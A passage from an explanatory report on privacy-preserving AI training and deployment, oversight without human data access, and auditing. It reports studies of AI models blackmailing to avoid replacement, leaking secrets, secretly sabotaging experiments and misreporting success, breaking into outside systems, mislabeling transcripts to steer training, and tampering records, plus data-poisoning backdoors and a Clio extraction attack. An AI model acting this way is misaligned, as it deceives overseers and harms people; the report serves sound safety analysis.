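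That is an improvement, but the system has so far trained only small models, with up to 10 million parameters. The largest assistants have at least ten thousand times as many. VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, is the largest language model that Google has trained with differential privacy from the start and released openly. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an ε of at most 2. They gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages, and it did not continue any of them with the original text.

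VaultGemma was less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized Google model trained without the privacy limit. It scored 11% on a trivia test, while Gemma 3 1B scored 40%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual-accuracy scores on science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. The models' training differed in other ways, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Extra factual errors would matter much more to a hospital than to someone choosing the next word of a text message.

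The protection also depends on what counts as one contribution. VaultGemma's limit applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), so it protects a patient who appears in many passages less well. For seven passages, the general bound rises to an ε of 14, which guarantees almost no privacy. Gboard's limit covers everything from one device, which protects the phone's owner better. In a hospital, though, a per-device limit suits patients less well, because each patient's notes pass through many devices that also hold other patients' notes.

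### Errors and bias

Developers often look at raw examples because they don't yet know what is wrong. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) lists six tasks that usually depend on this, including checking that data arrived intact, working out why a model makes certain mistakes, labelling examples and finding groups that the training data leaves out.

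Suppose a fault in the hospital's export software deletes the allergy line from every note. A model trained on those notes would learn that discharge summaries don't mention allergies. It might score well in tests, because the test notes came through the same software. A doctor who read ten of the notes would probably notice that the allergies were missing.

Differential privacy can make some errors worse. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a presentation by the US standards agency, warns that the noise it adds affects small groups more and can create or amplify bias. If 50,000 notes concern heart disease and 20 concern a rare disorder, noise that hides one note hardly changes what the model learns about heart disease, but it may keep the model from learning about the rare disorder. Nobody could then read those 20 notes to see what the model had missed.

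Developers can fix some biases without reading the data. Gboard's older system favoured phones that were often charging and on Wi-Fi, and its Japanese model learned from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available. The enclave system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used them all equally, an improvement Google could measure by counting phones.

### Planted documents

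Attackers may plant material in the training data, which is called data poisoning. They usually aim to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests rarely include the phrase, so the model seems normal.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that an attacker needed to plant roughly the same number of documents in the training data of each model tested, regardless of the model's size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would be impractical for large models. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in the data. These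 documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The team trained 72 models in all, to test different amounts of data and rule out luck.

Planting 100 documents was not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples of good behaviour. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

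The backdoor in the study only made models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the team did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. It is still uncertain how many documents an attacker would need to plant a more dangerous backdoor in a much larger model.

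### Does privacy hide the attacker?

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. If the third phone in the earlier example had sent an update of 1,001 instead of 1, the total would have been 1,012. The server's operators might suspect a problem but could not tell which phone caused it. With 6,500 phones, they would probably miss a subtler change.

Differential privacy helps protect against backdoors because it limits each person's influence on the model, including an attacker's. If a backdoor has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing without the attacker, then with an ε of 4.7, an attacker who makes one contribution can raise that chance to at most about one in 9,000. But the limit weakens quickly as the number of contributions grows, and at 250 it is useless. If the limit applies to each account, an attacker who submits 250 conversations from one account is still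 held to a single contribution. The guarantee gives no useful protection if the limit applies to each passage, as in VaultGemma, or if the attacker opens 250 accounts. The noise added during training may still make a backdoor harder to learn in practice, but Daly and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues report no tests of this.

Enclaves have an advantage here over secure aggregation because the program inside can examine each upload separately and discard suspicious ones. However, developers have to write that program without having seen what attackers send.

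### Would a human reader have caught them?

Anyone who opened one of the planted documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment would have noticed it, because each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then hundreds of random words and symbols. But a planted document would have been hard to find. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which is about 155 million documents if they averaged 1,680 tokens, as the planted ones did. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have had a 1.6% chance of finding any of the 250 planted documents.

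Keeping people out of a dataset that large loses little of the protection that random reading would give. It loses more if people would otherwise investigate what software had flagged. A simple program could pick out pages of gibberish, and a person could then recognise an attack and search for others like it. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. A developer that cannot open the data loses part of that advantage, because it can inspect only the model. The loss may be permanent. Google's enclave system is designed to stop decrypting uploads after a set time, such as 30 days, so a developer who discovered a backdoor a year later could not go back to the data to find out who had planted it.

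Human reading is most useful in fine-tuning, where datasets are small and each example has more influence. The planted examples in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments paired harmful requests with helpful answers, which a reviewer would probably notice. Software is not always a good substitute. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which most of the automated filters found none of the 100 examples planted among 5,040 harmless ones. One person could read the whole set in about 86 hours at a minute per example, but people also miss rare things, and the test did not include human readers.

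### Debugging data that nobody can see

Augenstein and colleagues offer the best answer to these worries. Developers usually want to know about a pattern in the data rather than any particular person, so they can train a second model to learn the pattern under differential privacy, then read artificial examples it generates.

The researchers tried this on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers' questions, after introducing a fault that joined the first two words of 10% of sentences. Developers of a real keyboard would notice a sudden rise in unknown words without knowing why. The researchers trained a small model to invent words like the unknown ones. Before the fault, its most likely inventions were programming terms such as "regex". Afterwards, they included "i have" and "i am". No real word contains a space, so the cause was obvious without anyone reading a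 post. The ε was 9.22, close to the weak end of the table above.

A second experiment simulated a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques, with a fault that swapped black and white on half of the phones. The researchers trained one image generator on users for whom the app worked well and another on users for whom it worked badly. Comparing the blurry letters that the two generators produced revealed the fault. The simulation had only 3,400 users and an ε of about 10 million, which gives no privacy protection. The researchers calculated that with 2 million users, ε could fall to between 1.48 and 2.38.

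The method should work for the missing allergies, because the fault affects every note and artificial notes would lack the allergy line too. But someone would still have to read the artificial notes and know that the line belonged there. In both experiments, the developers also knew where to look because they had first seen a rise in unknown words or in corrections by users. A backdoor gives no such warning until someone uses the trigger.

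Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that finding a fault that affects only a small amount of data needs further research. This gap is serious for planted documents, because a private generator cannot reliably reproduce what any one person contributed. It will therefore tend to leave out a lone attacker's documents along with other people's secrets.

Private statistics can do better when the developer knows what to count. At an ε of 1, a published count of how many people's notes contain a certain phrase would usually be within three of the true number. If 250 accounts had each planted a note with the same unusual trigger, the count would expose them, but if one account had planted all 250 notes, the true count would be one and the noise would hide it. Developers can also search for phrases they have not thought of. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) reports that Google has used enclaves to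 discover words missing from Gboard's vocabulary. A similar search might find an invented trigger word that many accounts used, but not a trigger made of ordinary words in an unusual order.

A developer could also keep a small part of the data readable, for example by asking some patients to let a reviewer see their notes. This would probably catch the missing allergies and other widespread faults with little loss of privacy. It would work less well for bias, since patients who agree may differ from those who refuse. An attacker who knew which notes people would read could also tamper only with the others.

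## Who gains power when staff cannot see the data?

A developer that cannot read its training data has to trust the programs that filter and count it, and an operator that bars its staff from reading the hospital's conversations has to trust the programs that screen those conversations. People still have power over the data because they write these programs, but machine-only access leaves that power with fewer of them. It also gives AI systems access that employees used to have, and leaves fewer employees who might notice wrongdoing or refuse to take part in it.

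### Control over software changes

Suppose the hospital's assistant runs in an enclave whose software may tell the operator only one thing. When a classifier gives a conversation a self-harm score above 0.9, the software sends a category and a severity. An engineer could change this rule in several ways:

- lower the threshold to 0.5, which might raise the hospital's alerts from two a month to 40;
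- attach the sentence that triggered the alert, supposedly to help staff judge it;
- add a recipient, such as an insurer;
- add a condition, so that the other changes apply to one hospital, or only to notes that mention one patient.

The engineer can make each change in a few lines of code without opening a patient's notes. An update can affect every customer at once, so it can reach many more conversations than a reviewer who reads them one at a time. If 1,000 hospitals each sent 2,000 requests a month, the new software could take sentences from any of those two million monthly requests.

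Retraining the classifier changes which conversations score above 0.9 without changing the main program. An engineer might also keep the threshold in a separate settings file. An attestation covers only what the chip measures, so if the chip doesn't measure that file, the engineer can edit it without changing the fingerprint. To let outsiders check its rules, an operator should therefore have the chip measure the thresholds, the alert format, the list of recipients and the classifier's weights.

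Operators can also require a second engineer to sign each change. The earlier calculation gave each of five engineers a one-in-1,000 chance each year of secretly changing the software, or about one in 200 for the group. If honest reviewers caught every bad change, a thief would need to recruit two of the five. With ten possible pairs, the yearly chance would fall to about one in 100,000 (10 × 1/1,000²). But if an honest reviewer misses a well-hidden change one time in five, the yearly chance is about one in 1,000. On these guesses, a bad change is about a hundred times more likely to get through because a reviewer missed it than because two engineers conspired.

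The calculation also assumes that the engineers act independently, which they don't if a manager tells both to sign. Two signatures from the same company protect customers from a rogue employee much better than from the company itself. The hospital or an independent body could provide one of the required signatures instead, but it could then delay urgent security fixes.

Published source code and reproducible builds let outsiders see a change, such as the line of code that attaches the sentence, even when the whole company supports it. This is most useful if the operator must publish each version some days before it takes effect, because otherwise the notes may already have left by the time outsiders see the change. Urgent fixes would need an exception, but an engineer with something to hide could call almost any change urgent.

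Still, it is safer to have five people who could be bribed than 500. An operator can vet five engineers carefully, pay them well and review every change they make. Each change also leaves a record that an investigator can read later, while a support agent who memorises an address leaves much less evidence. These safeguards reduce the risk of bribery, but they don't help against a chief executive who wants the notes. The engineers work for the chief executive, who can replace five reluctant people more easily than 500.

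### AI systems as insiders

An AI system that reads confidential data has some of the same opportunities to abuse its access as a human insider. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested whether 16 models from several companies would do so. Each model played Alex, an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could read every message and send its own without approval.

In the main test, the researchers told Alex to serve American interests. The emails then showed that the company was adopting a more global strategy, that an executive called Kyle planned to replace Alex that day with a system that shared the new goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. In another scenario, the models could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival. The researchers ran each model 100 times in each version.

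| Motive in the scenario | Possible abuse | How often models did it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail | 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash; 80% for GPT-4.1; 0% for Llama 4 Maverick |
| Replacement only | Blackmail | 86% for Claude Opus 4; about 0% for GPT-4.1 |
| Conflicting goals only | Leaking blueprints | From 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three models |
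| Neither | Blackmail or leaking | No blackmail; one leak, by Llama 4 Maverick |

Rules against the behaviour helped only partly. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%.

The conditions were very artificial. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way for Alex to achieve its goal. For example, colleagues had already failed to persuade Kyle, and nobody could reach the chief executive. The researchers also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a real assistant would blackmail anyone. An assistant that summarises overdose notes also normally has neither motive. But the experiments show that a model can misuse what it reads without anyone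 asking it to.

### How newer models behave

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. That is real progress, although a good score on a known test can mislead. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail but didn't improve results on a broader assessment. Training that explained the reasons for good behaviour generalised better. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

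Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. By Anthropic's own scoring, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for saying little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

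Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, a research agent had objected to an experiment and its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's key numbers with zeros and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did, though several intervened openly. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers had refined the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

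Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

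In four other cases, Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that a partner had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of these cases, which the company reported in July. The company discovered the fourth while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates models, and then had software search about 481 million transcripts chosen more widely. That search found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could not have run either search if it hadn't kept transcripts. In the *System Card* (2026) for its September models, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing such incidents. None of this shows a model abusing customers' private data, but it does show that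 not being human is a weak reason to trust software with sole access to data.

### The Binance theft

An AI system can also be a dangerous insider when an attacker controls it. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* attributes the theft to North Korean hackers and summarises Binance's first report. The operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and later stole the money through a third engineer's computer. On 20 October, they used one of Binance's AI tools to help reach two more engineers' machines.

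Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks only the AI tool was new. The other steps were a fake recruiter, a malicious file, a poisoned tool for installing software, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal told the newspaper. Segal has a commercial interest in the subject, because Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity on video calls. But Segal advised running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, which costs nothing, and not counting on spotting a fake recruiter.

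Segal's account suggests that Binance could have done a lot to prevent the theft without any new theory of AI risk. Narrower deployment permissions might have stopped attackers who controlled an engineer's computer from taking control of the exchange's software. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*, reports that the company has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected to the affected engineers.

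The AI tool still matters, because it gave the attackers access that they did not have to steal from a person. Similarly, if the hospital's assistant can search every patient's records, anyone who takes control of the assistant can too, even if the operator's staff cannot read any of them. To prevent this, the hospital would have to limit the assistant to the records of the patient whose doctor is using it.

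### Tighter limits on software than on staff

The best reply to these worries is that an operator can restrict software far more tightly than it can restrict a person. Alex could blackmail Kyle because it could email anyone, but a misuse classifier doesn't need email access. The operator can also erase a program's memory after each conversation, which isn't possible with a human reviewer.

Suppose the software around the classifier accepts only 20 categories and three levels of severity, so each alert is one of 60 possible messages. If the classifier used its alerts as a code to leak the notes, each alert could carry roughly one letter, and a page of 2,000 characters would take about 2,000 alerts. The operator would surely notice long before then. This limit protects the notes much better than a reviewer's promise to keep them confidential.

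A classifier's alerts can be false even if what it can send is tightly limited. Lynch and colleagues tested this with AI judges, which are models that label what other models have done. Each judge read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens, and had to label whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

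When the researchers told judges that developers would train future models to avoid the behaviour in transcripts labelled "non-compliant", Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of 90 attempts. When they said this about transcripts labelled "compliant" instead, its error rate fell to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74% to 3%. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that an honest label would lead to worse models.

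Judges from other companies had much lower rates of this error (11% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro), but the researchers had chosen situations that Claude models tend to care about. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 7%, but the model then often declined to give a label.

The result is troubling for an operator that sees only labels. A model might conclude that the police should not hear about overdoses and omit an alert, and staff could not check the notes to find the omission. A simple classifier that doesn't reason about consequences is unlikely to do this. For more capable models, the operator could avoid explaining what the labels are for. It could also regularly insert invented conversations whose correct labels it knows, although a model that recognised them could still deceive the operator.

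### Employees as witnesses

Restricting access to data also reduces the number of people who might notice and report wrongdoing. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases its members investigated in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed about 24% of the frauds.

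Automated monitoring of transactions and data first detected far fewer of the cases, no more than 5%. But it found them sooner, after a median of seven months compared with 12 for tips, perhaps partly because software is better at catching simple schemes.

These were mostly thefts from an employer, which the employer wants to know about. A company that secretly trains on a hospital's notes has no such wish, so frauds committed by companies are a closer comparison. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds by large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought each one to light.

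| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

The employees' share may be too low, because employees may have secretly tipped off journalists who got the credit. Dyck and colleagues also found that having inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud. The effect disappeared when they gave larger cases more weight, which suggests that outsiders will work to uncover a scandal if it is big enough. Detecting smaller abuses, such as an operator's misuse of one hospital's notes, may depend more on someone who comes across the evidence at work.

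Neither study examined access to private conversations, and an accountant can notice false invoices without reading patients' notes. The studies are stronger evidence for keeping well-informed employees than for giving everyone access to all the data.

### People who can refuse

Employees can also refuse to do something wrong. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, considers what could happen if AI replaced them. The report points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and other workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems that surpassed human experts at tasks such as strategy and cyberattacks could do this work. A head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company might then seize power with help from very few people. An executive might also give AI systems secret loyalties that others could not detect.

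Machine-only access is a much smaller change than replacing an army, since the operator still employs engineers and reviewers who can refuse. But they have to know that something is wrong before they can refuse. An engineer may refuse to install a new alert rule if they see that it picks out the patients of one opposition politician, but probably won't if they see only "update category 14". In the Tumbler Ridge case, staff could argue about calling the police because they knew what the user had written.

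The number of people who know about a wrongful order also affects whether anyone reports it. Suppose 20 employees know about one and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead and all respond in the same way, the chance stays at 5%. Employees influence one another, so they are never fully independent, but a workforce of identical models is less varied than almost any group of people.

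Lynch and colleagues tested whether AI agents would refuse to help an invented founder who was closing a company and wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Developers can therefore get models to refuse, at least in a scenario like this one, but a dishonest leader can choose which model to use.

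Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties. Tom Davidson, a researcher there, went further on the Future of Life Institute's podcast and suggested that AI systems could report suspicious activity to several powerful people. They might do this more thoroughly than busy employees would.

Developers mostly discourage AI systems from reporting misconduct to outsiders on their own initiative. OpenAI's rules for its models, as Lynch and colleagues quoted them in mid-2026, told a model to refuse to help with a crime but not to act as a law enforcer. This is reasonable because a model may be wrong about someone's guilt and cannot take back what it has disclosed. When Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI company that was misrepresenting a safety test, most models leaked information to outsiders in at most one of 20 runs.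 Davidson's proposal could still work if the company authorised the reports and named the recipients in advance, ideally including someone the chief executive could not dismiss.

### Legal protection for AI workers

Human witnesses take a considerable risk. In Dyck and colleagues' study, 82% of the named employees said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

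California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the problem. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

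SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. It probably wouldn't protect an annotator who noticed that the operator was training on the hospital's notes. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law, which might include a privacy violation but perhaps not a breach of contract alone. In May 2025, Senator Charles Grassley introduced a federal whistleblower bill specifically for AI workers, including contractors.

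The European Union protects whistleblowers more broadly. Its Whistleblower Directive covers contractors as well as employees, and already covers breaches of data protection law. The AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act itself from August 2026. Workers can normally go to the press if an official report does not lead to appropriate action, or immediately if the public is in imminent danger.

Legal protection may not be enough to persuade employees to report wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, although their data ended only two years later. Financial rewards seemed to work better. Under a federal law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In health care, where such rewards are more likely, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with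 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no comparable reward.

### Reporting without reading the data

Many witnesses can report misuse without seeing the raw data. In ACFE's fraud cases, about a third of tips came from outside the organisation, mainly from customers and suppliers. An engineer who is told to attach patients' sentences to alerts can report the order without having seen the sentences. A finance employee might notice payments from an insurer, and a hospital might complain that the operator knows things it shouldn't.

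An operator that keeps conversations closed can still help by letting staff see the rules, the history of software changes and the number of alerts each customer produces. It should also give staff a channel for reporting concerns to someone outside their management line, such as a board committee or the affected customer. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) found that frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with formal reporting channels and 17 months at those without, though better-run organisations may catch fraud faster for other reasons too.

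Staff also need to know that reporting won't get them punished for something else. Segal points out that an engineer who ran a fake recruiter's code has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal proposes that employers promise in advance not to punish people who come forward.

These channels work best when the wrongdoing shows up in an instruction, a payment or a piece of code. The workers who reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses could not have learned from a log of software changes what the glasses were recording.

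## How can auditors check a system whose data they may not see?

An outside auditor can learn from a log of software changes which program handled the hospital's overdose notes, but not whether the program worked correctly. South (2025) accepts in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* that privacy can be in tension with auditability, which means leaving enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to check what happened. How serious the tension is depends on what the auditor wants to know.

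| What the auditor asks | Evidence that can help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the operator running the program it says it is? | Attestation, published source code, a transparency log | Whether the program is any good |
| Does the program do what the policy says? | Test cases with known answers, grouped summaries, private statistics, audits inside an enclave | Rare cases, and faults nobody thought to look for |
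| Are the effects acceptable? | Complaints, appeals, interviews, some reading of real conversations | How to weigh a false alarm against a missed poisoner |

An attestation can identify the program without anyone reading a conversation. Judging the program's effects is much harder, because some of the evidence lies outside the operator's systems. Suppose the assistant follows its policy perfectly and alerts the hospital to every worrying mention of an overdose. Doctors who are tired of the alerts might start leaving overdoses out of their notes. An auditor could discover this by talking to the doctors, but not by inspecting the software.

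### Test cases with known answers

Auditors can invent conversations, decide in advance what the system should do with each, and send them through an ordinary customer account. Suppose an auditor writes 300 poisoning plans and the misuse classifier flags 285. The classifier then probably catches between about 92% and 97% of plans like these. This method works even though real poisoners are rare, because the auditor writes the test cases.

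Measuring false alarms takes more cases. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, 300 invented discharge summaries will probably trigger no alerts, while 30,000 will trigger about 30. Software can write most of the summaries.

The hospital can run such tests too. It could invent 50 patients with allergies and count how many of their summaries mention the allergies. It could also add a fictional patient with a very unusual name to its notes. If a later model can reproduce that patient's history, the operator probably trained on the notes. The operator may have trained on them even if the model can't, because models don't memorise everything they train on.

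These tests find only the kinds of failure their designers thought of. An auditor who had not thought of the "food flavorings" trick might have approved Anthropic's earlier filter. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested.

### How much can random reading show?

Reading real conversations avoids the problem of imagination, but it is a poor way to find anything rare. Suppose a share p of all conversations involves misuse, and reviewers read n of them at random. The chance that they find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

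(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Conversations read without finding misuse | 95% upper bound on the rate | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 hours |

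In the earlier example, 100 of an AI company's 10 million conversations involved serious misuse, or 1 in 100,000. An auditor who read 300 conversations at random would have a 0.3% chance of seeing even one of those cases. After finding none, the auditor could say only that misuse probably made up less than 1% of the traffic, which would still allow for nearly 100,000 cases. Showing that the rate was no higher than 1 in 100,000 would require reading 300,000 private conversations, which would take a dozen people about a year.

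The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every case they read. If they miss 30% of cases, as volunteers did when searching for rare objects in pictures, 300 clean readings support an upper bound of 1.4% rather than 1%.

Reading a random sample works well for finding common faults. If 5% of summaries leave out an allergy, an auditor who checks 60 of them against the original notes has about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission.

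Auditors find more real cases by reading alerts than by reading conversations at random. The classifier in the example raised 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so 300 randomly chosen alerts would include about three real cases. Reading those 300 would give auditors a good estimate of how often alerts are wrong, but no information about the five cases the classifier missed, which are among the nearly ten million conversations it didn't flag.

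### Grouped summaries

Software can read all the conversations and show people only the patterns. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe roughly these steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers.
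3. It discards any group that comes from too few accounts or contains too few conversations.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

Anthropic tested its Clio tool on 19,476 invented chats whose topics the company already knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Using it to analyse 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

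Clio can also check a classifier. Anthropic had a second model score how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Similarly, if a group called "summarise notes on overdose patients" had many flags but low scores, auditors would learn that the classifier was raising false alarms without having to read the notes. The method fails if the classifier and the second model misread the notes in the same way.

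The minimum group size protects privacy by discarding small groups, which may include the misuse an auditor most wants to find. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a ring of 20 attackers would never appear in the results. For this reason, Anthropic turns off the minimum and the final privacy check when it uses Clio for safety investigations. Authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. They used this access to confirm that many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on one topic were working together to produce spam. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot rule out a kind of misuse or find a single extreme case.

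In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR use the privacy-protecting version. Each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic ran the queries and gave the team the resulting groups (Anthropic, 2026). The agreements left the researchers free to publish unflattering findings. But Anthropic's staff reviewed every group first and altered or removed a small share of them, including descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards, which an auditor might need.

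The researchers could not check the categories against the conversations, which Anthropic admits makes errors hard to catch. They tested their questions on WildChat, whose public chats they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in every one. Auditors should therefore always allow the answer "nothing notable".

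The groups' privacy is also in dispute. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the material it planned to publish, and the team identified nobody. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats in their own copy of Clio to manipulate its summaries. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented medical chats they targeted.

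Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, because the attacker would not know when a study was running and most planted chats would not be in the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design. If a large study samples one conversation in 1,000, the victim's chat has a 99.9% chance of being left out. An audit of every conversation from one hospital would lose that protection, so grouped summaries may become less private as the auditor's question becomes more specific.

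### Private statistics from an enclave

Differential privacy offers a firmer limit, because it adds noise that hides whether any one record affected the result. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google runs to produce such statistics inside enclaves. As in Google's enclave system for training keyboard models, only the programs named in a device's policy can decrypt its record. A language model can read each record separately and sort it into a category. Another program counts the records in each category, adds noise and releases the totals. The service that releases the decryption keys also tracks how often the programs have used each record, so that Google cannot average out the noise by repeating the count.

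The system's transparency log leaves out the exact instructions for sorting the records. The policy fixes the privacy settings but not these instructions, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever they are. An outsider can therefore confirm that a total is private, but not what it counts. If Google reported that 400 summaries had left out an allergy, an auditor would also want the log to include the question the model had answered.

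Cheu and colleagues list other limits. Someone might still learn something from the size of the encrypted files or the timing of the computation, and outsiders cannot verify that the system deletes data on schedule. The noise also hides one-off events, such as a leak of a single patient's notes.

### Running the whole audit inside an enclave

An AI company may refuse to give an auditor its model, while the auditor may want to hide the test so that the company can't train the model to pass it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that keeps both secret:

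1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that scores the answers.
2. An enclave starts up and proves which software it is running.
3. The auditor sends it the encrypted test, and the company sends it the encrypted model.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. It signs a statement linking the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

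The hospital's computer could later compare the fingerprint of the model it was sold with that of the model that was tested, which would stop a company from submitting one model for testing and selling another. Others, including the organisation OpenMined in 2023, had already used enclaves for evaluation, but Schnabl and colleagues consider that work less general and harder to reproduce than their own.

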